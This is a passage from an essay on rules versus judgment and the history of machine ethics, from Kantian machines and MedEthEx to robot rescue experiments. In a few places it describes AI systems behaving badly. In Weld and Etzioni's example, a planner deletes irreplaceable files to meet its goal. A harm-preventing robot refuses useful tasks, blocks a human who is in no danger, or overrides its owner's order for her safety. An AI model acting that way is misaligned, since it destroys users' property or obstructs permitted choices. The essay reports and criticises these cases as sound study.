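For Schauer, one purpose of rules is to allocate power. The law forbids police officers to carry out electronic surveillance without a court order, except in certain emergencies. An officer might reasonably conclude that spying on a particular suspect would do more good than harm. Schauer would still deny him the authority to do it, because adding an exception revises the rule, and that is someone else's job. Similarly, Congress may not by itself raise the minimum age for senators from thirty to thirty-five, even if the change would be an improvement. Smart and his opponents pictured one person who both makes the rules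 and applies them. Schauer agrees that rules are of little use to such a person, but a legal system divides the work among many people.

Applying a bad rule strictly also leaves its correction to the people with the power to change it. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), as Schauer recounts, the Supreme Court enforced the plain words of the Endangered Species Act to protect a three-inch fish, at a cost of millions of dollars. Congress amended the Act the same year, but amending a rule takes too long to help anyone who needs an exception within minutes.

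Schauer's other reason is that an official who may depart from a rule whenever the result seems silly will sometimes be wrong about what is silly. He compares the expected harm of obeying the rule in every case with the expected harm of letting these particular officials decide, multiplying the frequency of each kind of error by the damage it does. He doesn't claim that obeying the rule always does less harm, and he has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how often officials go wrong.

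### A thousand requests at the gate

Whether a strict ban works better than a guard's judgment depends on the details. Suppose 1,000 drivers ask to enter the park, 10 of them driving ambulances to an emergency inside. The right policy would admit only those 10. A strict ban turns everyone away and so makes 10 errors. A guard who uses his own judgment and is wrong 3% of the time makes 30. If all errors were equally bad, the ban would be three times better.

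But turning away an ambulance is much worse than letting in a car. Say that the first costs 100 and the second costs 1. The ban then costs 10 × 100 = 1,000. The guard, on average, turns away 0.3 ambulances and admits 29.7 cars, so he costs

0.3 × 100 + 29.7 × 1 = 59.7.

The guard makes three times as many errors and does about a seventeenth of the damage.

To see when this reverses, let *p* be the share of requests that come from ambulances and *e* the guard's error rate. Each request costs 100*p* on average under the ban, and *e*(100*p* + 1 − *p*) under the guard. The ban is cheaper when

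*e* > 100*p* / (100*p* + 1 − *p*).

With 10 ambulances in 1,000 requests, the guard would have to be wrong slightly more than half the time, worse than a coin toss, for the ban to do better. The threshold is this high because the ban was a poor rule to begin with. Leaving the gate open to everybody would admit 990 unwanted cars and do 990 units of harm, which is less than the ban does. When ambulances are rarer, the threshold drops to error rates that a real guard might have.

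| Requests | Ambulances | Guard's error rate | Cost of the ban | Cost of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3% | 1,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 1,000 | 1,194 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3% | 100 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 100 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3% | 100 | 303 |

Changing the sign to "No vehicles except ambulances" would prevent nearly all the harm the ban causes without giving the guard much discretion, because anyone can recognise an ambulance. Some emergencies would remain, such as a taxi carrying a woman in labour, but they are far less common. If they make up one in 10,000 requests, the last row of the table applies and the strict rule works better. Writing the common exceptions into a rule therefore strengthens the case for applying the rest of it strictly.

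This conclusion can also reverse, because a rare exception may be unusually serious. If turning away the taxi causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the total loss over those 10,000 requests is 1,000 with the ban and about 330 with the guard.

The arithmetic also depends on the guard being wrong equally often about ambulances and cars. A real guard would rarely mistake an ambulance, but he might often believe a driver's plausible story. Drivers also adapt, so more of them will ask to get through if they know the guard can be persuaded than if the gate never opens.

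### Particularism and its critics

The guard in this example knows what to look for, since an ambulance on an emergency call always has a claim to enter. Ross had similarly held that having made a promise is always a reason to keep it, even when something else outweighs it. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubted that any moral consideration always counts the same way. He argued that a feature that counts for an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. He developed this view, called particularism, from 1983 onwards and stated it most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004).

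For example, borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you learn that he stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you no longer have any reason to return it to him, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs. Pleasure can make something better or worse. An outing is better if people enjoy it, but a public execution is worse if the crowd does. Dancy found the same pattern in reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its red appearance is a reason to think it is blue.

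If Dancy is right, neither a longer list of exceptions nor a set of weights will fix a moral rule, because each new exception may have exceptions of its own. A defender of Ross can answer that the book example describes the duty carelessly, and that the duty was always to return property to its owner, which still holds. Dancy would then look for a case in which the revised duty fails. This is the same dispute over redrafting, applied to moral principles instead of traffic laws.

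Particularism is a view about what makes acts right, so it does not settle what rules a park should have. A particularist could consistently favour a strict ban on vehicles because the guards are bad at judging individual cases.

Brad Hooker raised a practical objection to particularism in "Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad" (2000). Suppose a neighbour offers to help with your harvest next month if you help with his today. If all you know about him is that he thinks a promise sometimes has no moral weight, you have less reason to rely on him than on someone who thinks it always has some. A society of particularists would therefore find it harder to cooperate. This objection revives Kant's concern about trust without his absolute ban on lying. Dancy can reply that a particularist may be fully dependable, and that a theory can be true even if it would be unfortunate for everyone to believe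 it. That reply is sound on the question of truth, but it doesn't help people decide what to teach their children or put into a code of conduct.

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker argues for judging acts by the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences if nearly everyone accepted it. The rules must be simple enough for ordinary people to learn, and one of them requires people to break the others when necessary to prevent a disaster. The householder may therefore lie to the murderer, but nobody may break a promise for one extra unit of good. This answers much of Smart's objection, though someone still has to judge what counts as a disaster.

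Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge challenged Dancy's reasoning in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They accept for the sake of argument that the force of a reason can depend on context, but deny that this rules out principles, since a principle can include the conditions. "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" is a general statement, and it covers both the outing and the execution. When nobody can list all the conditions, McKeever and Ridge allow a default principle, which holds unless some further feature of the situation explains why it does not. They also argue that people who can reliably tell right from wrong in new cases must be responding to conditions that somebody could in theory state, so the search for those conditions is worth continuing.

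They are right that Dancy's examples do not prove his conclusion. But a default principle is useful only to someone who can already recognise the further features. And even if good judgment follows a pattern, people with good judgment may be unable to write the pattern down.

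## The case for giving machines rules, 2000–2018

A programmer has to write down some instructions for a machine to follow, even if nobody can write down everything that good judgment responds to. Around 2000, a few philosophers and computer scientists began asking which parts of moral philosophy a programmer could use. They held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, and the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on the subject in 2006.

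Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach supplied much of the vocabulary by dividing designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, a scheme that Sanwoolu (2025) summarises. A top-down designer picks a moral theory or a list of rules and has the machine apply it. This category includes utilitarianism as well as Asimov's laws and Kant's ethics, so it covers more than rules. A bottom-up designer starts without a theory and lets the machine learn moral habits from examples, much as a child does. Hybrid designs combine the two, which is hard because the parts come from different philosophies and different kinds of software.

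In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested an extreme bottom-up approach in which household robots could search the web for what most people do and think. Microsoft's chatbot Tay later showed the risk. It learned to converse from Twitter users, and when some of them sent it racist and misogynistic remarks, it replied with similar ones until Microsoft shut it down. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) draw the lesson that what people do never settles, by itself, what anyone ought to do. A machine that learns from behaviour still needs a separate principle to tell good examples from bad ones.

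### Powers and Kant's test

Thomas Powers looked for that principle in Kant. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first presented in 2005 and 2006, he argued that a machine needs rules for action, that computers handle rules well, and that Kant offers a procedure for producing them, so nobody would have to list wrongs in advance. Powers was content for the machine to produce a "simulacrum" of deliberation, and suspected that many humans manage no better.

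Kant's procedure tests a maxim, the principle on which someone acts. A full maxim includes the circumstances, the act and the purpose. The machine would model a world in which everybody in those circumstances with that purpose does the same thing, and check for a contradiction. If it finds one, the act is forbidden. If the maxim of not doing the act leads to a contradiction, the act is obligatory. If neither maxim leads to a contradiction, the act is permissible.

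Powers considered three ways of reading the test, beginning with mere consistency, in which the machine checks the universal version of the maxim for a logical contradiction and does nothing else. Kant's own example is a man who needs money and borrows it with a promise to repay that he means to break. Made universal, his maxim becomes

for every person *x*: if *x* needs money, then *x* makes a false promise.

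This sentence doesn't contradict itself, because it is true of any world in which all needy people make lying promises. The machine would therefore classify the lie as permissible. It would do the same for "when somebody annoys me, I will kill him". Powers saw that the test might forbid only obvious contradictions, such as a plan to keep a door both locked and unlocked.

To get Kant's verdict, the programmer must add some premises:

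- If everyone who needs money makes false promises, nobody believes such promises.
- If nobody believes them, nobody can get money by making one.
- The man will get money by making one.

There is now a contradiction, but the first two premises are facts about lenders and do not come from logic. They are also only roughly true, since some lenders will believe anyone. Powers therefore considered a reading based on commonsense practical reasoning, which requires a nonmonotonic logic. In such a logic, unlike ordinary logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion. For example, a machine may infer from a friend's promise that he will come to dinner, then withdraw the inference when it learns he is in hospital.

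However, somebody has to supply a great deal of knowledge about how people behave, and the moral verdict depends on that knowledge. More of it can even make the test worse. In an example from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a man's maxim is to buy clockwork trains but never to sell them. If everybody did that, there would be no sellers and so no trains to buy. A machine given this knowledge would forbid him to be an ordinary customer. Computing the conclusions is also a problem for an argument that starts from the claim that rules are tractable. In Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980, the best-known logic of this kind, no program can reliably confirm even the conclusions that do follow, unless the programmer restricts what the rules may express.

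On the reading of Kant's test that Powers called coherency, the machine compares each new maxim with those it has already accepted, much as a person revises a set of beliefs. When maxims conflict, it must choose which to give up. Suppose it has accepted "always answer questions truthfully" and now considers "never tell a would-be murderer where his victim is". If older maxims take priority, it rejects the new one. If it had considered the two in the opposite order, it would protect the victim and reject the rule about truthfulness. Powers recognised that the machine would need rules of priority for admitting maxims, which Kant's test doesn't provide.

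*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, a 2020 survey, found that all three readings had remained abstract, with no proposal for implementing them. Powers made a reasonable case that a computer could run a version of Kant's test, but he did not show that a version that is easy to compute would give moral guidance.

### Do the benefits need strict rules?

The general case for rules doesn't depend on Powers's argument, because a hospital or a legislature can supply rules that Kant's test cannot. Supporters of rules cite four practical benefits: checking before use, a record of each decision, explanations, and clear responsibility. All four require explicit rules. An explicit rule can have exceptions, so it matters whether these benefits also require strict rules.

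Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello argued for advance checking in 2006. They used deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation and permission to ordinary logic, and hoped to prove that a robot takes only permitted actions and performs all the obligatory ones, barring conflicts among them. They thought a formal proof was perhaps the best way to establish trust. The client could choose the ethical theory. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* records that they worked with a utilitarian version of deontic logic, so this kind of proof doesn't require a deontologist's rules.

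Exceptions make a rule harder to check in advance, but it can still be checked if they are all listed, though the list may be long. A computer can quickly go through all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no conditions. An exception such as "unless there is a good reason" makes a proof impossible, because nobody has defined the cases it covers.

A rule-based machine can keep a simple record of its decisions, showing for example that it applied the general rule at 9.02 and an exception at 9.05. A program that adds up expected harms can log its sums too, but an investigator may find it hard to explain why one harm counted for 40 points and another for 35.

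Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson argued that a machine that behaves well still lacks something if it cannot justify its behavior by a principle. They relied on the philosopher James Moor's distinction between an implicit ethical agent, whose designers have made it safe, and an explicit one, which represents ethical principles and uses them to choose. A cash machine that counts notes correctly is only an implicit agent. An explicit agent can justify a choice by an exception as easily as by a rule, but strict rules do tend to give shorter explanations, which are of some use to a person whose request the machine has refused.

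The best argument for strict rules concerns responsibility. If a machine may set a rule aside whenever it estimates that doing so would bring better results, the people who wrote the rule can fairly deny having chosen what it did. This resembles Schauer's point that rules allocate power. Leaving the machine to invent exceptions blurs responsibility, but writing exceptions into the rule does not, because the people who write them are as answerable for them as for the rule itself.

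### Duties with numbers

The Andersons built a system that could take more of a situation into account and still explain its decisions. They started from Ross's prima facie duties and tried to add a procedure for weighing them, which Ross had not provided. With Chris Armen, they chose one medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

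Their program, MedEthEx, describes each option by how far it satisfies or violates three duties, on a scale from +2 to −2. The duties are to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands what is at stake and is free of such pressures as pain or irrational fear. Consider a man who refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because he has an irrational fear of tablets. Plausible scores would be:

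| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Difference | +4 | +4 | −2 |

The program compares the differences with a rule it has learned from examples. Under this rule, the worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would even slightly violate the duty to avoid harm, or severely violate the duty to do good. The fearful patient's case meets both conditions, so the worker should try again.

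If the man instead refuses because of a lifelong religious conviction, his decision is fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +2 for autonomy and the difference falls to −3. Under the learned rule, the worker should accept his refusal, even though he will probably die. Adding up the differences would favour trying again in both cases, giving 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 in the first and 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 in the second. The system takes in graded information, but its learned rule gives absolute priority to a fully autonomous refusal.

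The Andersons found the rule using inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that outputs readable conditions. The program starts with a rule that makes every action preferable to every other, then adds conditions until the rule covers the right answers and excludes the wrong ones. The dilemma had only 18 possible cases. Four of them, plus the same four reversed as wrong answers, were enough to produce a rule that got the other 14 right. The Andersons said that, as far as they knew, nobody had stated this rule before.

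The result is neat, but the problem is very small. The Andersons took the correct answers from a discussion of similar cases by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that other experts agreed. People also make many of the moral judgments before the program runs, such as deciding that fear of tablets impairs autonomy and religious belief doesn't. The system still leaves things out. If the worker has already asked five times that morning, asking again may be harassment, but the scores will be the same unless the designers add another duty or rescore the old ones. The Andersons allowed for such additions, but making them means redrafting the rules again.

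They then applied the learned rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the greatest harm a missed dose could cause, how many hours that harm would take to develop, and similar figures for the benefit. The duty scores change over time. EthEl reminds the patient when the rule favours a reminder, and notifies the doctor if the patient keeps refusing and the stakes are high enough. A strict schedule, with a reminder at eight o'clock and an alarm at nine, would treat a vitamin pill the same way as a heart drug.

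In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim object that the Andersons' method rests on intuitions, which can conflict. They also argue that their own Kantian theory better explains when autonomy deserves respect. With Donaldson, they later added that professional ethicists' moral intuitions are as open to bias as other people's. The Andersons had chosen medicine partly to limit this problem, because doctors and ethicists already agreed about many cases. Their approach is weaker where there is no such agreement.

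### Rules that give way to other rules

Defeasible logic admits context without any numbers. The programmer writes general rules, writes more specific ones that may contradict them, and states which prevails. The park with its ban on vehicles needs three lines:

*r*₁: vehicle(*x*) ⇒ keep out(*x*)

*r*₂: ambulance on a call(*x*) ⇒ let in(*x*)

*r*₂ > *r*₁

The double arrow means "normally". If the machine's only data is that a vehicle is at the gate, it keeps the vehicle out. If the data also shows that the vehicle is an ambulance on a call, both rules apply, the third line settles the conflict, and the gate opens. In ordinary logic, the first two lines would then produce a contradiction, from which any conclusion would follow. Without the third line, a defeasible logic would draw neither conclusion, and the designer would need to specify what the gate does by default.

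The computability claim is partly defensible if the rules are defeasible, meaning that other rules can override them. In 2001 the computer scientist Michael Maher proved that, for defeasible rules without variables, a program can find every conclusion in time proportional to the size of the rule set. The program is also easy to inspect, because a reader can see which rule overrode which.

Researchers have used related methods for moral problems. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* describes a program that used answer set programming to formalise Kant's imperative together with Constant's objection to it. In answer set programming, the programmer writes rules with exceptions, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. Wright's 2018 thesis, *Rightful Machines*, proposes the same technique for conflicts of obligation in semi-autonomous machines, but would resolve them by standards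 of justice and law, not by anyone's ethical preferences.

The method lets a drafter add an exception without rewriting the old rules, but the drafter still has to think of the exception. If the rules open a gate to no vehicles except ambulances, it stays shut for a taxi carrying a woman in labour.

### After a rule has been broken

Drafters are especially likely to forget to specify what a machine should do after it has breached an obligation. Logicians call an obligation that arises from such a breach a contrary-to-duty obligation. Ross's duty to make up for a missed appointment is an example.

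Imagine a care-home robot that ought to deliver a resident's pills at eight. It ought to be the case that if the robot delivers them, it records the dose as given. If it doesn't deliver them, it ought not to record the dose. A locked door stops the robot and the pills never arrive. With O for "it ought to be that", *d* for delivering and *r* for recording, standard deontic logic represents all this as

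O(*d*), O(*d* → *r*), ¬*d* → O(¬*r*), ¬*d*.

The first two formulas imply O(*r*), that the robot ought to record the dose, and the last two imply O(¬*r*), that it ought not to. If the robot acts on the first conclusion, it enters a dose the resident never had, and a nurse who reads the record will not give the missing pills. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, about a man who ought to help his neighbours and ought to tell them he is coming.

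The contradiction arises because standard deontic logic treats as obligatory whatever happens in all ideal worlds, where nobody has broken a rule. In all of those worlds the pills arrived and the robot recorded them. Dyadic deontic logic avoids the contradiction by making obligations conditional. O(¬*r* | ¬*d*) means that in the best of the worlds where the pills did not arrive, the robot makes no entry.

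Many rule sets have a simpler version of the problem, because they contain no instructions for what to do after a rule is broken. If the robot's only rules are to deliver pills at eight and to record what it delivers, it has no guidance after a missed delivery on whether to bring the pills late or call a nurse. A rule-based governor, which vetoes any plan containing a breach, could even stop the robot from calling the nurse. The missed delivery cannot be undone, so if the governor counts it against every plan, it will veto them all. A designer can add a fallback rule for use after a breach, such as stopping and raising an alarm, but somebody has to check that stopping is safe.

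### Objections to the whole project

Ryan Tonkens argued in "A Challenge for Machine Ethics" (2009) that building a Kantian machine would violate Kant's ethics. For Kant, a moral agent is free and rational, and nobody may treat such a being merely as a means. An engineer who made a true Kantian agent to serve people, and designed it so that it could not do wrong, would therefore violate the ethics he was installing. This is a good objection to building an artificial person, but it is much weaker against a machine that runs a version of Kant's test without being free, which is all that Powers proposed. Sanwoolu argues at length that software can conform to Kant's principle without being a moral agent. For example, if banking software overpays a customer, the error may matter morally, but nobody blames the program.

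In "Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics" (2014), Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics, whatever the design, may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because people disagree about ethics, computers have limited time and information, and the world is complicated. Even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society, since much depends on who uses the machines and for what. A defender can accept nearly all of this, because a safety measure needn't be perfect to be worth having. But Brundage's point weakens the strongest argument for formal rules, because a proof that a robot never performs a forbidden act applies only to the robot's description of the world, which may be wrong.

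*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* illustrates this difficulty with a robot that is asked to carry a box to a van. To obey the rule "Don't help anyone commit a theft", the robot has to know whose box it is. Obeying even simple ethical rules requires a robot to solve the frame problem (roughly, working out what an action will change and what it will leave alone) and to infer what the people around it believe and intend. Checking a rule may be quick when somebody has already supplied the facts, but finding those facts takes more work, whether or not the robot uses rules.

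Rules also have to be interpreted, and Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that programmers face a trilemma over words such as "harm" and "autonomy". If they fix the meanings strictly, the machine will behave mechanically and offend people's moral sense. If they let the machine interpret the words freely, it may find loopholes that justify something appalling. If it learns the meanings from human behaviour, it will copy human failings and perhaps magnify them.

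*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) presents a program that implements Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. It shows how much a verdict depends on the exact meaning given to the rule. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Everyone ends up happier, but the program forbids the gift because Bob uses Alice and her happiness is not one of his goals. If her happiness is added to his goals, the same gift becomes permissible.

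Bentzen and Lindner give two definitions of "treated as a means". One covers people whom the agent affects in the course of bringing about the goal, and the other covers anybody whom the action directly affects. Their test case is a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The narrower definition permits diverting the tram, because the one death contributes nothing to saving the five, but the wider definition forbids it. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice of definition to whoever builds the model, so two strict Kantian programs could produce opposite decisions in the same case.

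Arvan's case against strict meanings is less convincing than his trilemma as a whole. His main illustration comes from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a detective instead of a child from a car crash because the detective is slightly more likely to survive, a choice the detective finds inhuman. But a robot that compares chances of survival is closer to one maximising expected benefit than to one obeying a prohibition. Arvan anticipates the reply that the robot had the wrong principle, and answers that any strictly interpreted principle would lead to acts most people reject, because human moral understanding isn't strict. Every strict principle may lead to some such acts, but that doesn't show that they would be common or that free interpretation would do less harm.

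Arvan's own solution is for machines to imitate how he thinks people settle moral meanings, which is by imagining different pasts and futures and then negotiating with one another over how to apply a principle. He expects machines to do this more reliably than humans because they have more processing power. That is a large assumption, and letting a machine renegotiate the meaning of "harm" as it goes along removes most of what made rules attractive to engineers.

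Later Kantians have tried to answer the charge that universal rules ignore context by including the context in the maxim. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), which implements Kant's first formulation of the categorical imperative in a dyadic deontic logic, takes this approach. "I will lie" and "I will lie to a murderer to save his victim" are then different maxims, and the test may treat them differently. But this also lets someone add details until a maxim passes. A maxim of promising falsely "whenever I need money on a Tuesday and have a scar on my left knee" could pass because lenders would go on trusting everyone else. The system rejects badly formed maxims, such as those whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal. However, *Automated Kantian Ethics* concedes that the system cannot tell which circumstances are morally relevant, and leaves that problem to future work.

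Kim and colleagues instead take the ethical principle from philosophy and use machine learning to supply the facts that the bare consistency test lacked. Their machine holds action plans of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A", and applies the principle to turn each plan into a factual question. For the false promise, the question would be whether borrowers could still get loans this way if everyone with the same reasons lied. Machine learning can estimate the answer from data about lenders. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, replies that applying such formal principles still takes ethical insight, which the formulas don't contain. Someone has to describe the plan before the machine can test it, and a description that omits the victim will produce a question that looks harmless.

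Sanwoolu argues that people use practical judgment to notice what matters in a situation before they form a maxim, so Kant's universal test never had to supply sensitivity to context. She suggests that a machine could do an equivalent job with transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, which would pick out the morally important facts. This is a fair defence of Kant, but it makes the machine harder to inspect. Engineers may be able to examine the rule it finally applies, but nobody can read off from a transformer which facts it will pick out first, as they could from a list of rules.

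## Programs and robots built to obey Asimov's laws, 1994–2019

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn Asimov's First Law into something a program could check. They were writing about planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In their example, a planner is told to bring a disk below 90% full and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape.

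To avoid this, the planner needs something more precise than the word "harm". A designer could give every state of the world a score, but then the planner might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Weld and Etzioni settled for any plan that reaches the goal within fixed limits, and defined two kinds of limit.

A "dont-disturb" condition must survive every step of the plan. If it is true of something when the order arrives, it must still be true after each action. For the disk, the condition would be

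dont-disturb(*f* is on tape, or *f* still exists).

Before adding "delete paper.tex" to its plan, the planner checks whether deleting the file would violate the condition. It would, unless a copy is on tape, because the file will no longer exist. The planner may ignore a conflict if the effect was already true at the start, but this file exists. If an action has the bad effect only in some circumstances, the planner can prevent those circumstances, but deleting a file always removes it. The planner must therefore either copy the file to tape first or reject the deletion and look for another way to free space.

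A "restore" condition has to hold only at the end. The planner may uncompress old mail files to search them for a message, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. Dont-disturb conditions take priority over the user's order, which takes priority over restore conditions. The planner will therefore not destroy documents, but it will leave a file uncompressed if it cannot otherwise carry out the order.

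This work supports the computability claim. The time to check an action grows only in proportion to the number of its effects and the size of the condition, although the search for a permitted plan can still take very long. The conditions also prevent a past breach from paralyzing the planner, as it can a rule-based governor, because the planner compares everything with the state of the world when the order arrived. A file deleted yesterday does not count against today's plans. The tape condition is over-inclusive, since it protects a useless temporary file as firmly as a doctoral thesis, but the usual harm is one unnecessary copy.

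Weld and Etzioni assumed that the planner has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. These assumptions are tolerable for a program managing one user's disk, but not for a machine operating on a street. Weld and Etzioni also left the First Law's other half, the duty to prevent harm, largely unsolved. A program could try to stop a user from breaking the conditions, but it would lack information about the user's goals and might tidy up while the user was still working. It might also reject useful tasks so that it could search constantly for dangers to avert.

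### A robot, a hole and a stand-in for a human

Twenty years later, a team based at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that carried out the duty to rescue in one simple situation. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the experiment, which used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The team named one of them A, after Asimov, and used another, H, as a stand-in for a human. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Only A's software received the hole's position. H drove straight ahead and turned only when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle, so A could save it by getting in its way.

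Every half second, the system went through the same steps:

1. A tracking system located the robots and measured their headings.
2. A simulator on a laptop played out about 30 possible moves for A, each for ten seconds ahead, assuming that H would continue in a straight line.
3. The program scored the danger that each move would bring to A and to H.
4. If H was equally safe whatever A did, the program chose among the moves that were safe for A. Otherwise it chose the move that was least dangerous for H.

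Winfield and colleagues illustrated the scoring with four moves, where 0 means safe, 4 a slow collision and 10 a fall into the hole:

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to H |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that considered only its own safety would stand still or go left. Under the rule in step 4, A goes right despite the risk of a collision, because no other move keeps H out of the hole. A could not have rescued H under a simpler rule against collisions.

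On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A diverted H in every run. The team then added a second stand-in, H2, and pointed both at the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, noted that A clearly had time to save one in those 14 runs. The videos showed A setting off towards one robot, turning towards the other, and losing too much time to reach either.

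### Why the robot hesitated

The First Law partly causes the dilemma, because a robot that can save only one of two humans breaks it either way. But the law doesn't require a robot to turn round halfway through a rescue, so the hesitation must have come from the way the program applied the law.

The program had no rule for choosing between H and H2. Winfield and colleagues considered adding one but decided against it because they thought such a choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Winfield adds in his post that they wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma. A rule for breaking ties might not have helped much, because real robots never start in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so exact ties would be rare. A rule such as "if both are in danger, save H first" would have worked better, since it gives the same answer even when the measurements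 fluctuate.

The controller also kept no record of which rescue it had begun. Suppose H's danger score is 7.1 and H2's is 7.0, and half a second later the scores are reversed. A turns round, although hardly anything has changed. At the speeds in this experiment, A travels at most 5 centimetres in half a second. Going that far the wrong way and back takes a full second, during which H moves 7 centimetres closer to the hole.

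Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, blames these repeated fresh decisions for the dithering. This is the most convincing explanation, though a set order of rescue would probably have solved the problem too. The team tested neither remedy. Deciding afresh also helped, because H did not travel in a perfectly straight line and each new simulation corrected A's prediction. A better controller would keep updating its predictions but change course only when the other rescue became clearly more urgent.

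The experiment is weak evidence that strict rules ignore context. Robot A hesitated because it kept no record of which rescue it had already begun. That fact mattered and was easy to record, but the omission was in the controller, not the First Law. A program that simply tried to save as many robots as possible could hesitate in the same way without that record. The robots also weren't following a strict rule in the ordinary sense. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, explain that the working program added up weighted scores for such things as A's distance from its goal and the danger to the other robots. The team chose weights that made the sum behave like a ranking. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* calls the robot's ethics consequentialist and describes a duty-based robot as much harder to build.

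The program worked every time with one stand-in but failed in 14 of 33 runs with two, so a team that tested it with only one would have thought it reliable. This contrast is more useful than the failure rate itself, which doesn't show how often such a robot would fail elsewhere, because the team had deliberately balanced the two dangers.

### A human who walks near lava

The hole in Bristol was a clear danger, and H always headed straight for it. Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) made the danger harder to judge in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*. Then master's students at the University of Bergen in Norway, they simulated a robot and an accident-prone human on a 15-by-15 grid with lava on some squares. In each round, the human and then the robot could move one square along a row or column. The human took the shortest route to a goal, even through lava, and the robot could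 save the human only by blocking the way.

The students had to define the terms of the First Law. They counted moving into the human's square as injury and letting the human enter the lava as allowing harm. The robot had no information about where the human was going, so it used the human's direction of travel and distance to the nearest lava to estimate danger, counting six squares as low and four or fewer as high. In their example, the robot left its own route after the human's fourth move, blocked the path to the lava, and later went on to its goal.

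They also tried a smaller grid with two humans. The robot went to whichever was in greater danger, and if the danger was equal, an arbitrary rule sent it to the human its program had examined last. The robot could go to only one human at a time, and in one of the runs they show, the second human was lost.

The most revealing result came when the students moved the human's goal so that the route passed close to the lava without crossing it. The human was in no danger, but the robot still tried to block the way. Its rule used distance to judge danger and left out the human's destination. The robot could not be certain of that destination, but the students suggest it could have learned something about it by watching for longer. By obeying its rule, the robot stopped somebody from going where they wanted, which is a real example of ignored context, though the harm is small.

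No single distance for stepping in would solve the problem. The robot and the human move at the same speed, so a robot five squares from the point where it must block the path needs about five moves' warning. It will arrive too late if it waits until the human is two squares from the lava, but if it always acts at six squares, it will obstruct people who are only walking past. Adjusting the distance to how far away the robot is would reduce both errors, but people can still change their minds at the last moment.

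Alvarez and colleagues concluded that the First Law is unrealistic because it requires certainty. Choosing the plan with the best chance of saving someone may satisfy a utilitarian, but a robot obeys the law only if the person comes to no harm. The law also doesn't specify how hard a robot must try for a failed rescue to count as obedience. And a robot could keep its owner safe by never letting her leave the house. The Second Law would not help her, because the robot would refuse her order to step aside as a threat to her safety. Counting lost freedom as a harm would help, but people disagree about when help becomes interference, so the robot would need different settings for different users.

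Most of these objections concern the duty to rescue people from harm, which requires predictions about them. The robot on the grid had little to base such predictions on. It could obey the ban on moving into a human's square without knowing where anyone wanted to go, just as Weld and Etzioni's planner can protect a file without knowing what Sam is doing.

### Four experiments with humanoid robots

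The students had borrowed their basic design from experiments with real robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two NAO robots, small humanoids that can walk and talk. One played the human, and the other had an "ethical layer" that acted as its governor. The arena had two tables, A and B, and in each experiment the researchers designated one as dangerous.

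About once a second, the ethical robot's program guessed which table the "human" was heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then considered going to A, going to B, or stepping into the other robot's path at one of three points. For each option the program could reach in time, it simulated where both robots would end up and calculated how safe they would be there. With *d* as the distance from the danger in metres, the formula was

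safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

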